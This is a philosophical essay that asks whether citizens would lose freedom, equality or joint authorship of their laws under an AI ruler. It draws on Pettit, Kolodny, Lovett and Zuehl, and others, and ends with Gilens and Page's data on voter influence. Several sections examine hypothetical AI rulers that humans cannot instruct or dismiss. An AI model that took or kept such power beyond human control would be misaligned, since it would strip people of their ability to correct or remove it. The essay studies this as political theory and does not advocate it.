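Pettit's test for whether control is strong enough concerns the people who lose. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near a woman's home, and she dislikes the decision. The system passes if she has good reason to think it was just tough luck. That means she had an equal share in controlling the process, and its proper working would have put the prison there even if no official had anything against her. The system fails if the authorities could have chosen her street out of spite or indifference and nobody could have stopped them. Pettit stresses that the test concerns what she has reason to think, so whether she is actually bitter or content doesn't determine the result.

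The slave at stage 9 does badly on this test. The 10,000 can forbid him things that they allow one another. Nozick gives him no court to appeal to and no constitution that limits what they may vote on, and never mentions whether he can leave. Pettit lists these as separate powers that a state must not have: to stop people from leaving, to single some of them out for worse treatment, and to make whatever general laws it likes without regard to the citizens' views. He accepts that everybody has to live under some state. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* he argues that a state doesn't dominate its members merely by continuing to exist, because there is no acceptable alternative to its existence.

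We can therefore add a tenth stage. The 10,001 adopt rules that apply equally to everyone, let anyone leave, and appoint judges whom a temporary majority cannot dismiss. The slave can challenge decisions in court, in the newspapers or through street protests, and the others accept his right to do so. He still almost never casts a decisive vote, but he no longer lives at the others' discretion. On Pettit's view, he stops being a slave at this stage, mostly because of these protections rather than his vote.

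Nozick would probably object that the others still take part of the slave's earnings, whatever the procedure. But the added stage does answer the argument about AI rule that uses his tale. If much of a citizen's freedom comes from these protections, showing that her vote is negligible doesn't show that she has nothing to lose under AI rule.

Brennan would accept the courts but deny that they need the backing of voters. For a time, courts without elections might even protect people better than the courts of many democracies. But this arrangement is hard to reconcile with the condition that control be unconditioned. If nobody outside the government can do anything when it ignores a ruling, people have their rights only while it chooses to respect them, just as the slave has his four free days only while his master allows them.

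### Appeals that usually fail

Pettit doesn't require challengers to win often, so contestability can be worth more than a vote even though most people who appeal against a decision or march against a policy don't get what they want. We can learn rather little from the success rate alone. Suppose that 95 of every 100 appeals against planning decisions fail. The courts may strike down unlawful decisions so reliably that officials seldom make them, or the minister may be able to dismiss any judge who annoys him. In the second case, an appeal is like the slave's speech at stage 7, in which he tries to persuade people who will then do as they please.

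One could tell these countries apart by looking at cases in which the challenger was right and the government badly wanted to win. If the government sometimes loses such cases and obeys, the channel has some force of its own. Protest is harder to judge because no one has to rule on it. A march has force if it frightens a party before an election, even if the party never admits it, but it is closer to persuasion if it works only when it happens to move a minister's conscience.

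Many people also cannot afford to use the channels formally open to them. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that the institutions Pettit proposes are not enough for equal influence, which would also require avoiding certain electoral systems and lowering the social and economic barriers to becoming a legislator. It adds that Pettit overlooks the latent difference in power between legislators and everyone else. If these criticisms are right, existing democracies meet Pettit's conditions only partly, and perhaps only to a small extent for poor people.

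This supports Millidge's argument somewhat, because the people least able to contest decisions now would lose the least of that ability under AI rule. But people can now try to gain more of it. Tenants who can't afford lawyers, for example, can campaign for legal aid. Under AI rule, such a campaign could succeed only if the AI agreed with it.

### Can a crowd be a master?

Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. However good the laws are, a large enough group of your fellow citizens could overpower you if they all decided to. Nothing outside the group would stop them, so they seem able to interfere with you at will, and there are always many such groups. Popular control of the state appears to make this worse, since people who can restrain the state can presumably also turn it against you. If Simpson is right,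 everyone already lives under domination, and AI rule would only replace one master with another, as Nozick said stage 6 does.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett replied in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (2019) that we can't judge what a group can do without asking whether its members can coordinate. For example, a thousand people could drive a neighbour out of town if they all joined in. But if each expects the rest to stay at home, and knows that anyone who attacks her alone will go to jail, none of them is in a position to drive her out. The law restrains each of them, even though it couldn't stop them if they all acted together.

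Pettit defends a similar reply. He distinguishes an agent's capacity to interfere with you from the possibility that such an agent will come into being. Strangers might some day band together against you, and you should worry about that according to how likely it is, but nobody yet has power over you. By contrast, hostile racists who fill a café do dominate a customer if each knows that the others will back him up if he tells the customer to get out, even if they let the customer drink his coffee in peace.

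The people as a whole have to be organised enough to check the government, but Pettit argues that they are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, and can't work out a new plan for any purpose they like. He compares them to lifeguards who have set responses to a few emergencies on a beach, whereas the council that employs the lifeguards can consider any danger and decide what to do. Drivers together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't mean they can together attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing so.

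Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley who sides with Simpson on this point, objects that the people need no elaborate plan, because they would only have to stop restraining the state and it would do the rest. Pettit says this is like supposing that drivers who jointly follow the rules of the road could jointly decide to stop. Each driver follows the rules because he expects the others to, and there is no signal that would make them all stop.

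I think this reply is right about isolated individuals but too optimistic about minorities. A majority that shares a prejudice may not need a new plan to act on it, since elections already provide one. White voters in the country with the permanent minority know they will have one another's support, like the customers in the café. So the reply shows that Simpson's impossibility claim is false, but a particular person's freedom depends on whether courts and a constitution actually protect that person from a hostile majority.

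The reply also bears on collective power, since a large group may, like the medieval peasants, have no way of acting together. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant's subjects could bring him down by withdrawing the taxes and obedience he depends on. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, since each subject obeys because they expect the others to, and they have no shared plan for stopping. If he is right, abolishing elections, unions and courts takes power from people even though their numbers stay the same, and people under AI rule could take no comfort in the idea that humanity could always rise up.

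### Kolodny on standing below others

Kolodny thinks Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people object to standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny (2024) calls this objection freestanding, meaning that we cannot explain it by some further harm that hierarchy does.

Kolodny develops the idea in two articles titled "Rule Over None" (2014) and in the book *The Pecking Order* (2023). Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, recounts an example from the second article, in which a class of ascetic warriors governs a society with perfect justice. The warriors give everyone their due and take no more than their own share, offsetting any advantage of office by going without elsewhere. Kolodny thinks they still plainly rank above everyone else. He identifies three marks of such a hierarchy: some people have more power than others, their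 commands are more reliably obeyed, or their race, wealth or lineage wins them more consideration. He makes an exception for people who could use greater power but are firmly disposed not to, because they recognise that others are entitled to this restraint.

Any state seems to put some people above others, because the state is, as Kolodny writes, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". One of the conditions he thinks can remedy this is equal influence, which holds when no one subject to a decision has more opportunity to influence it than anyone else. A citizen who has as much opportunity as every other individual can say, in Kolodny's words as quoted by Pettit, that "there's no one to whom I can point" as a superior because of greater influence.

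This is a comparison between people, so the size of each share doesn't matter. A one in 60 million chance of deciding an election is enough if everyone else has the same chance. Kolodny can therefore accept the first premise of the powerlessness argument and still say that taking away one person's vote wrongs her. Losing her vote would change almost nothing about what governments do, but it would put her below everyone who kept theirs.

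He rejects the more obvious idea that people have an interest in influence for its own sake. In a large democracy, each citizen has so little influence that such an interest would barely be worth having. It would also give citizens odd grounds for complaint. If a country's population doubles, each citizen's influence falls roughly by half, but we don't usually think the newcomers have wronged the existing citizens. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes one kind of freedom as simply having no master, and says that a solitary hermit has it. The hermit has this freedom without any influence over anyone's laws.

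Kolodny's account gives a surprising answer to Nozick's question. The slave plainly has less influence than the others at stage 7, but if everyone votes, he has equal influence at stage 8, even though they count his ballot only to break a tie. Kolodny's test of formally equal influence is in effect the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which treats every pattern of other votes as equally likely. If the 10,000 split evenly, the slave's ballot decides the result at both stage 8 and stage 9. If they split 5,001 to 4,999, adding his vote to the smaller side gives 5,001 to 5,000, so it could not change the result at either stage. The two procedures therefore give the same result for every possible set of votes, and at both stages he and each of the 10,000 have the same chance of being decisive, about 1 in 125.

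So the slave already has equal influence at stage 8, and the last step adds none. If that step still matters, it must be because the others no longer treat his ballot as a separate reward for good behaviour. Kolodny can explain why that would matter, since he also counts being held in lower regard as a form of inferiority. On a theory concerned only with each person's influence, the two stages don't differ.

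### Objections to equal influence

Pettit complains that the formal requirement is very weak. Kolodny admits that a country could meet it even if the same minority always lost, or if politicians drew electoral districts to suit themselves. Pettit also notes that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary for avoiding inferiority if enough of his other conditions hold, such as officials being accountable and using their power only for impersonal reasons.

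A more basic problem is that elected officials have vastly more influence than anyone who votes for them. Kolodny (2014) answered that citizens delegate this power, as a client does to a lawyer, and nobody becomes her lawyer's inferior by hiring him. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, responds with the example of a slave whose dead owner's will lets him choose his next owner from a list. Choosing does not make him the new owner's equal. A voter must have some representative, just as this slave must have some owner, so having a choice does not explain why she is in a better position than he is. Ingham concludes that citizens need equal shares of arbitrary power, meaning power to settle matters by personal whim. If laws and voters hold a representative to her public role, she need not have more of this power than anyone else.

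Cox doubts that even the ascetic warriors must be superior to the people they govern. He suggests that unequal power is bad chiefly because the powerful can use it to build a hierarchy or to extract extra consideration from the less powerful. If he is right, democracy helps protect social equality but is not part of it. Warriors who wanted no deference, and got none, could then be the equals of the people they ruled.

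Ingham brings Kolodny's view closer to Pettit's, since both would then object to power that nobody can check. Cox moves it away from Pettit's, towards a concern with how power is used. The two versions differ most if the ruler is not a person.

### Who would be the superior under AI rule?

Pettit holds that any agent can dominate. A system is an agent if it can reliably pursue its goals as circumstances change, guided by its representation of its surroundings. His definition covers states and companies as well as people, and an AI capable of governing would clearly meet it. The 10,000-headed master is a crowd, which has to agree and organise before it can turn on someone, and this often protects individuals. A single AI system, or many copies with the same goals, might not have this difficulty.

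Kolodny's view gives much less reason to object to rule by an AI, because he holds that only natural individuals can stand in relations of superiority and inferiority to one another. If an AI replaced the ascetic warriors, the people whom he thought plainly superior would be gone. There would be no other people behind the robes and badges, and if all humans were equally powerless, no person would have more influence than any other.

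People might still have human superiors if the AI favoured some of them. Kolodny notes that a social framework nobody can influence may still give some people more power than others, and that those with less can object to this. It is harder to say whether the developers who chose the AI's goals would be superiors. They would have influenced everyone's future far more than anybody else, but once the AI ruled, they could no longer overrule it either. Kolodny thinks inferiority arises only in genuine relationships, so it would be strange to say that the developers, after their deaths, stood above people they had never met.

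It isn't obvious that Kolodny should limit inferiority to relations between natural persons. He calls it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body, and this is convincing for a company, since nobody meets one face to face. But people might talk to an AI ruler every day, ask its permission, and feel grateful or afraid. Kolodny treats such reactions as signs of submission to another person. He traces our dislike of hierarchy to the pecking orders of social animals, and it is hard to say whether that dislike would, or should, extend to a machine. He does allow that being subject to any alien power may be objectionable, but thinks inferiority to another person is the more serious complaint.

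### An AI that hears appeals

An AI ruler might hear every appeal promptly and free of charge, give reasons, and reverse itself in a third of cases. In day-to-day use, this would be better than most legal systems today. If the ruler put a prison next to someone's house, she might have excellent reason to think that it meant her no harm and would have treated anyone else the same way. Taken by itself, the idea of tough luck seems to fit her case well.

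But Pettit means it as a test for systems of popular control, and here the people control nothing. Their appeals succeed when the AI agrees with them, and it could close the appeals office at any time. So the arrangement is a much improved version of stage 7, but it still fails the requirement that control be unconditioned.

A supreme court also has the last word on a case, but only within a system that it does not control. Judges need other people to carry out their rulings, legislatures and voters can often change the law that they apply, and in most countries somebody else appoints their successors. If humans could similarly amend an AI's rules or remove it, it would no longer be an AI ruler in the sense used here. Several AI systems that checked one another would come closer to what Pettit wants, since he favours dividing power among independent centres. But if humans had no part in the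 checking, they would depend on how those systems chose to treat them, and on the systems not joining forces.

Designers might instead build an AI so firmly committed to fair appeals that it would never want to close them. Kolodny's exception for people who are firmly disposed not to use their power suggests that he might find this reassuring, but Pettit would not. He says that Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, would still dominate his wife Nora if he were entirely well-meaning and even regretted the power that the law gave him. Pettit thinks a person under such power has two separate reasons for concern. One is the chance that the other party will misuse it, which good design could make very small. The other is being under the power at all, which remains a concern however small that chance is.

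Anyone who shares the second concern has an objection to AI rule that holds even if Millidge's optimistic forecast comes true. Many people do share it when they consider a slave with a saintly master, but it is harder to know what they are reacting to. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". A human master has unchecked power over his slave and also stands above him as one person over another. A kind AI would have that power but would not be another person, so our reactions to human slavery are uncertain evidence about how bad it would be to live under such an AI.

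## An algorithm that writes perfectly just laws

A kind AI ruler would have both unchecked power and a will of its own, so if people objected to its rule, it would be hard to tell which of the two they objected to. Lovett and Zuehl describe a case of unchecked power without a will. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and returns perfectly just laws. A country then amends its constitution to replace its legislature with the algorithm.

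They think a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to do this, but that its citizens would still lose something valuable. The loss can't be worse government, since the laws are perfect. It can't be unequal power over the laws, since nobody has any. And the algorithm can't become cruel or favour some people over others, because it has no desires.

Some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl answer that the case is a high-tech version of an old complaint, often associated with Thomas Jefferson, about government by the dead hand of the past. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett (2020) imagines a founder so brilliant that people do better by following his detailed, unchangeable constitution than by deciding for themselves. The founder is dead, so he rules over nobody, but the people living under his constitution have almost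 no say in their laws.

### Why equality and freedom from coercion don't explain the loss

If democracy matters only because it gives everyone equal influence, the algorithm does just as well, since everyone's influence is zero. Kolodny accepts this result for rigid constitutions, which he thinks are bad only when they have bad effects. He could say the same about the algorithm, but then he would have to say that citizens who miss their legislature are mistaken. Daniel Viehoff, who values equal power as part of something like friendship between citizens, faces a similar difficulty, because people can be equally powerless and still be friends.

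*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies several theories of legitimacy to a superintelligent governor, including Thomas Christiano's egalitarian view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If nobody could follow the governor's reasoning, it might treat everyone as equals and still fail this requirement, because nobody could tell. If the algorithm published a clear justification with every law, this objection would no longer apply, but the citizens would still not be making their own laws.

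Other philosophers start from coercion. Anna Stilz, for example, holds that the state's coercion threatens people's autonomy unless it reflects their own judgments about how they should be governed. Lovett and Zuehl reply that only agents can coerce, so replacing the legislature with an algorithm removes a possible coercer and should, on this view, make nobody less free.

This reply is less convincing than the one about equality, because somebody has to enforce the algorithm's laws. A police officer who arrests a tax evader coerces him whether a person or an algorithm wrote the tax law, and Stilz could complain that the officer no longer acts on the citizens' judgments. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly describes AI as only the means of any coercion. It gives the example of a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed, which makes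 its passenger go slower without commanding her to. Lovett and Zuehl could use this example to repair their case by making enforcement automatic, so that bank accounts and cars stop working for illegal purposes. No officer would then coerce anyone, but the citizens would be no closer to governing themselves.

Their more basic objection is that both kinds of view treat self-government only as protection against something bad. They think it is also good in itself, much as people want to choose their own careers, not just to avoid being forced into one.

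### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl begin with private life. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, meaning that its important features express her intentions. On this view, her choices have to cause those features. A woman who chose her husband has a kind of authorship she would lack if a lottery had assigned him to her, even if she liked him just as much.

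No citizen can author national policy in this way. That would require control over it, and two people who disagree about the tax rate can't both control it. But people can also share intentions. Two partners may intend to paint their house blue together, though neither wants to paint it alone. Adapting an account by Michael Bratman, Lovett and Zuehl say that a group has a joint intention to do something when it meets three conditions:

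1. Each member aims at the group's doing it. Both partners aim that they together paint the house blue.
2. Each member has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible. One partner will paint the front and back, and the other will paint the sides.
3. The members respond to one another. Most are disposed to do their part just in case they think that enough others will do theirs for it to help. If one partner learns that the other will never paint the sides, she leaves the front alone.

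When a joint intention brings about an outcome in the normal way, the people who share the intention are joint authors of the outcome. The condition "in the normal way" excludes some odd routes from intention to outcome. Lovett and Zuehl think that if a third party constantly arranged the world so that these people's wishes came true, the people might not count as expressing their intentions. They don't require any one person to be decisive. Like Goldman, they think a vote can help cause a result that would have happened without it.

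In their main political example, many Democrats in 1932 aim to create Social Security together. They plan to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and are disposed to do so if they think enough others might. Their shared intention puts him in office, gives his party large majorities in Congress in 1934, and so leads to Social Security in 1935. These voters are its joint authors, although any one of them could have stayed home without changing the outcome.

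Authorship also requires real alternatives. On this view, it depends on how different and how acceptable the options seem to the people choosing. Someone choosing among five hundred nearly identical cereals has little authorship, and so does someone who must become an engineer or be shot. A group has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. The labourers who built the pyramids could not have decided to build cubes or go back to their farms, since anyone who started organising the others would have been executed. They were therefore not joint authors of the pyramids.

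The same reasoning applies to people who like what they are ordered to do. American privates presumably shared their generals' aim of liberating France. But a private who urged the others to invade Belgium instead would have faced a court martial, so the privates as a group had no other option and little self-rule. Similarly, people under AI rule might admire the AI's plans and work hard for them, but they would not have jointly chosen the result if they could not have organised to do anything else.

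Lovett and Zuehl go further in a footnote. Suppose a country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. Nobody interferes, and the voters get the government they chose. Lovett and Zuehl still consider the voters' authorship impaired, because the voters could not have put anyone else in power.

Citizens ruled by the algorithm still affect its laws, because they are part of the social conditions it responds to. If they have more children, it may return a different law on schools. But they don't have children as part of a shared plan to change school law, and the algorithm would return the same law whether or not they wanted it. The law therefore doesn't express any joint intention of theirs.

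### The objection from scale

According to premise 2 of the powerlessness argument, a person loses only the influence she had. A defender of that premise can accept everything so far and still say that one voter among 300 million is at best a negligible author of anything. Lovett and Zuehl call this the objection from scale and trace it to Benjamin Constant, who thought modern people could no longer enjoy the ancients' political liberty because each person's influence in a large state is "lost in the multitude".

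They could concede the point, and their theory would still give a reason to decentralise power radically or break up large states. It would also help explain what people lost when states grew. But they think the objection depends on a premise they can reject. What they call the individual proportionality premise says that how far you are the author of something is proportional to your own causal influence on it.

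On their account, a policy has joint authors because it expresses an intention they share. So how far someone is its author depends on how much the shared intention contributed to the policy, not on how much her own part in that intention did. The dam had the votes of 600 villagers, while a policy in a country of 100 million might pass with 60 million votes. If forecasts of the two votes were equally uncertain, a voter in the country would have roughly a hundred-thousandth of a villager's chance of being decisive. But the joint intention may be equally responsible for both results. Sharing it with more people doesn't weaken it, and Lovett and Zuehl point out that it moves governments because so many people share it.

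They accept part of the premise, since a person whose intentions had no causal influence would not be an author. Joint intentions consist of individual ones, and in their view each individual intention inherits some of the causal force of the whole, just as each atom's momentum contributes when a brick breaks a window. A voter therefore needs to make some contribution, but the degree of her authorship doesn't depend on its size. "Contribution" here has to mean helping to cause the result, since a voter in a landslide has no influence in the sense used in premise 1.

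In another footnote they consider a different reply, that a smaller share of a greater power may express a person's values equally well, since the United States can do more than California could alone. They find this interesting but don't endorse it, because deciding Californian policy matters more to Californians than helping to decide policy in Massachusetts.

Their rejection of proportionality seems to have an absurd consequence. If individual influence doesn't matter, the whole country might as well vote on whom a woman should marry. She would have one vote like everybody else and would be a joint author of her marriage. Kolodny and Brennan have both raised similar objections.

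Lovett and Zuehl give two answers. First, she would often be outvoted, and then she would not be an author of her marriage. Second, even when she won, she would have lost if she had wanted somebody else. People often want a good to be secure, not dependent on how things happen to turn out, as when they want protection from coercion that could easily have occurred. A woman who chooses for herself would be the author of her marriage whichever man she picked.

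The second answer explains the case, but it concedes to Constant that no voter has the individual control over national policy that people have over their marriages when they can choose whom to marry. A voter's authorship of policy depends on enough other people agreeing with her, which makes it less secure but not worthless. Friendship also depends on what somebody else wants, and people value it a great deal.

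A more troubling problem is that authorship can be so easy to acquire. Suppose a woman has always opposed a policy that 70% of voters support. She then changes her mind, joins their campaign and votes with them. The result is the same, but she has gone from authoring none of it to being as much its author as anyone. Lovett and Zuehl can reply that her new aim must be authentic, and compare her to a musician who joins an orchestra that would have sounded fine without her. The comparison has some force, since musicians value playing in orchestras and many people are proud to have voted for a historic law. Others will find that pride sentimental, and it is unclear what could settle the disagreement.

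If Lovett and Zuehl are right, premise 2 is false even if premise 1 is true. Under AI rule, a citizen would lose her part in the shared intentions that shape her country. The size of that loss would depend on how much those intentions achieve, not on her odds of casting a decisive vote. The loss would also be hers, not just the country's.

### Who authors anything in a real electorate?

Large electorates don't fit the three conditions as neatly as two house painters do. The third is especially demanding. Many Democrats in Oklahoma vote for president although they are sure their candidate will lose the state, and many other people vote from habit or duty. They would vote however many others joined them, so they aren't responsive in the way the third condition requires. The first condition is a problem too. Lovett and Zuehl imagine someone who voted for Roosevelt in 1932 to end Prohibition,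 with no thought of Social Security.

They also drop the usual requirement that all members of a group know they share the intention, because it is too demanding for large groups. They leave open what should replace it, and allow that another account of joint intentions might work equally well. The idea that millions of voters can share an intention seems most plausible when the intention is broad, such as removing a government or keeping public health care. Referendum campaigns and trade unions fit the account better than general elections do, because people often join them for a stated purpose and give up if too few others join.

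Losers are another difficulty, since a policy can't express the intentions of the people who voted against it. Lovett and Zuehl accept that losers enjoy less self-government than winners, and that a deeply divided society can achieve less of it than a united one. They regard this as a reason to make decisions in smaller communities, which usually contain less disagreement. But they think most losers still author a good deal:

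- Policy accumulates. A new government changes only part of what it inherits, so people who lost the latest election may still be authors of laws that they helped bring about earlier.
- People who disagree about details may agree about the general policy. Britons who argue over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can be joint authors of its existence.
- People who dislike a decision may share the intention that their country should decide such things democratically. They are then authors of that fact, though not of the decision.

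None of this helps a permanent minority much. The black voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example author almost nothing, and they may not share an intention to keep a voting system that always defeats them. Lovett and Zuehl accept that such minorities have little self-government. Premise 2 is therefore closest to the truth for people who already have the strongest complaint against their democracy. The algorithm would give them just laws, and they would lose little authorship.

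Ill-informed voters may do little to author their laws either. Lovett (2020) argues that ignorance, irrationality and the influence of politicians all undermine autonomous choice. He compares an ignorant voter to a graduate who chooses between banking and philosophy knowing only that one involves money and the other books. The graduate makes the choice, but not very autonomously. The choice would be no more autonomous if the graduate had chosen to be ignorant, for instance by taking a pill to forget everything they had learned about both careers.

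Lovett cites a 1954 survey in which fewer than half of Americans could name even one branch of their government, and a 1979 survey in which fewer than a third knew that President Carter wanted to cut defence spending. The first result is less damaging than the second. A voter may know that she wants cheaper medicine without being able to name a branch of government, and Lovett himself says the relevant knowledge is what she needs to identify the option that fits her core values.

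Larry Bartels measured this more directly by estimating how people would have voted in US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. Their actual votes deviated from those estimates by about ten percentage points on average, compared with twenty if they had voted at random.

Politicians can also change what their supporters want. Before the 2000 presidential debates, about 70% of the public favoured letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. After Al Gore opposed this in a debate, almost all of his strongest supporters who learned of his position adopted it. In another study, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on some issue. The letters shifted opinion, but adding arguments did not make them more persuasive. Lovett thinks people who follow their party in this way often distort the evidence to make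 their side look good, and that politicians who exploit this impair their supporters' autonomy.

He concludes that if citizens' shortcomings already prevent them from governing themselves, there is less reason to keep power from experts, which favours the powerlessness argument. He adds that equality may still be a reason to keep power from them, and that giving experts power would not make citizens any more autonomous. For example, interest rates set by the Federal Reserve express its will, not the people's.

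But this is a weaker argument for AI rule than for a central bank with a limited task. Lovett treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and voters can become better informed or learn to distrust a party that misleads them. Under the algorithm, they would not author any laws, however much they learned about politics. Lovett and Zuehl add that we may owe people the chance to make their own decisions even when they are in a poor position to use it, as parents owe that chance to their adult children.

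### A right that belongs to the group

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman avoid most of these difficulties by attributing self-determination to the group. In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), they argue that the value of democratic rule must rest on a collective right that does not reduce to the rights of individuals. Wellman says in an earlier essay, quoted in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025), that a group is autonomous when it, rather than its individual members, has dominion over its affairs.

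On this view, the right to self-government belongs to the people as a whole, so it doesn't matter how little influence one citizen has. The losers of an election don't need to share the winners' intentions either. If a well-governed country annexed its smaller neighbour and ran it better, the neighbour would have a complaint even if none of its citizens had ever cast a decisive vote. The algorithm would similarly deprive the people of their right to govern themselves.

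Lovett and Zuehl object that if the people form a group agent with a will distinct from any citizen's, it is a mystery why that agent's autonomy should make a citizen's life better. Millidge could likewise ask why the autonomy of a unified humanity should make the median person's life better. Joint intentions avoid the problem because they belong to the individuals who share them.

Altman and Wellman could reply that a wrong to a group needn't harm its members individually, and the annexation example somewhat supports this. But the powerlessness argument is about what ordinary people lose, so a right held only by the group is at most an indirect answer to it. The group view is more useful for explaining why outsiders should not impose even a good AI ruler on a country that doesn't want one.

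### Other kinds of AI ruler

Real AI rulers would differ from the algorithm in ways that matter more to some of these theories than to others. The table below applies four accounts of self-government to four rulers. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the theories, not their authors' own judgments.

| Ruler | Equal influence | Freedom from domination | Joint authorship | Group self-determination |
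|---|---|---|---|---|
| The just-law algorithm | No loss | Little loss, if no official can misuse it | Citizens author no laws | The people no longer govern themselves |
| An AI agent that follows its own judgment | No loss, if only people can be superiors | Severe loss | Citizens author no laws | The people no longer govern themselves |
| An AI that citizens can dismiss but not instruct | No loss, if each has an equal say in dismissing it | Partial loss | Citizens author its rule but not its laws | Partial loss |
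| An AI that chooses to do what the majority wants | No loss, if it counts everyone equally | Severe loss | Probably a large loss | The people get their way but are not in charge |

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman describes an AI agent that governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It would know what citizens prefer but decide for itself which preferences deserve weight. On Pettit's theory, this agent is much more objectionable than the algorithm, because it could interfere with people at will. The change makes no difference to joint authorship. Lechterman thinks that anyone who values democracy only for its results would be obliged to hand power to such an AI if it reliably governed better. He also doubts that the argument from social equality could rule this out, since the AI would not live among us or claim the privileges of a dictator.

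He notes that some philosophers would still expect people to feel alienated from a world they had not made themselves. He is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people might accept it in exchange for far less injustice. In a 2021 survey by IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of respondents in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. Replacing some politicians is much less drastic than abolishing the legislature, but the answers suggest that many people aren't firmly attached to human lawmakers.

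If a country had always lived under the algorithm, it would be hard to recommend replacing it with a legislature that sometimes sent innocent people to prison, just so that citizens could write their laws together. This suggests that joint authorship is worth less than a large gain in justice, though it may still be worth something.

Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to an AI that decides better than any humans could. He objects instead that a people under its rule would lack adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Citizens who campaign for decades to abolish slavery have achieved something together that they would not have achieved if an AI had abolished it for them. Joint authorship covers more than moral achievement, because people can jointly write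 foolish or unjust laws too, although Lovett and Zuehl are open to the idea that authorship of such laws may have no value.

An AI that people could dismiss would not strictly be an AI ruler. Lovett and Zuehl describe something similar in small societies whose elders decide everything but would lose their position if the community turned against them. The members are authors of the elders' rule, but not of their decisions. Citizens who could dismiss an AI would likewise be authors of its rule, if they had a decent alternative to it. If dismissing it would shut down the hospitals and the power grid, they would be choosing under a threat, like the man who must become an engineer or be shot.

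A country might also stop using its power to dismiss the algorithm. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that conditional authority would become unconditional if people thought a system was superintelligent, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) draws on early modern Reformed political thought for a framework that includes authorisation by the people and a right of lawful resistance. That right would help only if citizens could still judge when to use it.

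Slater considers a country that holds a single referendum and hands all policy to an AI named Landru, which keeps following the wishes and values of the people. He thinks Landru's decisions lack the citizens' authorisation. An employer who lets an assistant make important decisions may have no complaint about how they turn out but still feel left out of them. Slater proposes that the community authorise decisions, perhaps by voting on them, after receiving an explanation it can understand. Lovett and Zuehl's theory supports a further complaint. The people who voted for Landru authored its rule, but their grandchildren did not, and they are bound by a past generation's decision.

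Landru is also the hardest case for joint authorship, because it responds to what people actually want. Lovett and Zuehl reject legislatures chosen by lottery, even if they pass the laws everyone would support if better informed, because a hypothetical connection between citizens and policy isn't enough. Landru's connection is actual. But if it works by monitoring social media, it can detect what citizens want without their planning to contribute to anything, so the second condition for a joint intention fails.

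Asking people to vote would fix this. If the AI then had to carry out the result, it would be more like a very capable civil service than a ruler. If it could refuse but chose not to, the citizens would be like the voters whom a foreign power leaves alone as long as they choose the right party. Pettit would similarly object that their control depended on the AI's goodwill.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes collective self-determination as reducing our subjection to outside social structures that inadequately reflect our values. The paper also holds that democratic institutions are part of self-determination, not just a means to it, so an AI might not increase self-determination just by following the public's values closely. Lechterman adds that much of what people reveal online, such as through impulse buying and trolling, reflects their vices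 more than what they hope to become, and that many democratic theorists think people need public debate to work out what they want.

An AI that carried out the majority's wishes could also be much worse than the algorithm for a minority the majority despised. A country could avoid this by letting the algorithm strike down unjust laws and leaving everything else to voters. Justice probably doesn't settle how much to spend on parks or which days should be public holidays, so citizens could write many laws together without making any of them less just.

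## Whether voters change policy: evidence from the United States and Brazil

Voters' collective power would matter little if governments did as they liked once elected. The best-known evidence that governments do this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans told pollsters they wanted with what the federal government then did. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

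This is a more serious challenge than the low odds of casting a decisive vote, because if Gilens and Page are right, millions of typical Americans lack power collectively as well as individually.

### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002. Each asked a national sample whether it favoured a specific change in federal policy. The team then searched news reports, government data and congressional publications to find out whether the change happened within four years. They had three measures of who wanted it:

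- For average citizens, they used the percentage in favour among people in the middle of the income distribution. Surveys sort incomes into different brackets, so Gilens estimated this figure from the pattern of answers across brackets.
- For economic elites, they used the same percentage among people at the 90th income percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars.
- For interest groups, they counted powerful lobbies and industries on each side. A group with a mild preference counted half, and they took logarithms so that an eleventh group added less than a second one did.

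They put these measures into a regression, which estimates how the chance of a policy passing changes with one measure while the others stay fixed. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient alongside the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' support | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens' support | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups' support | 0.59 | 0.56 |

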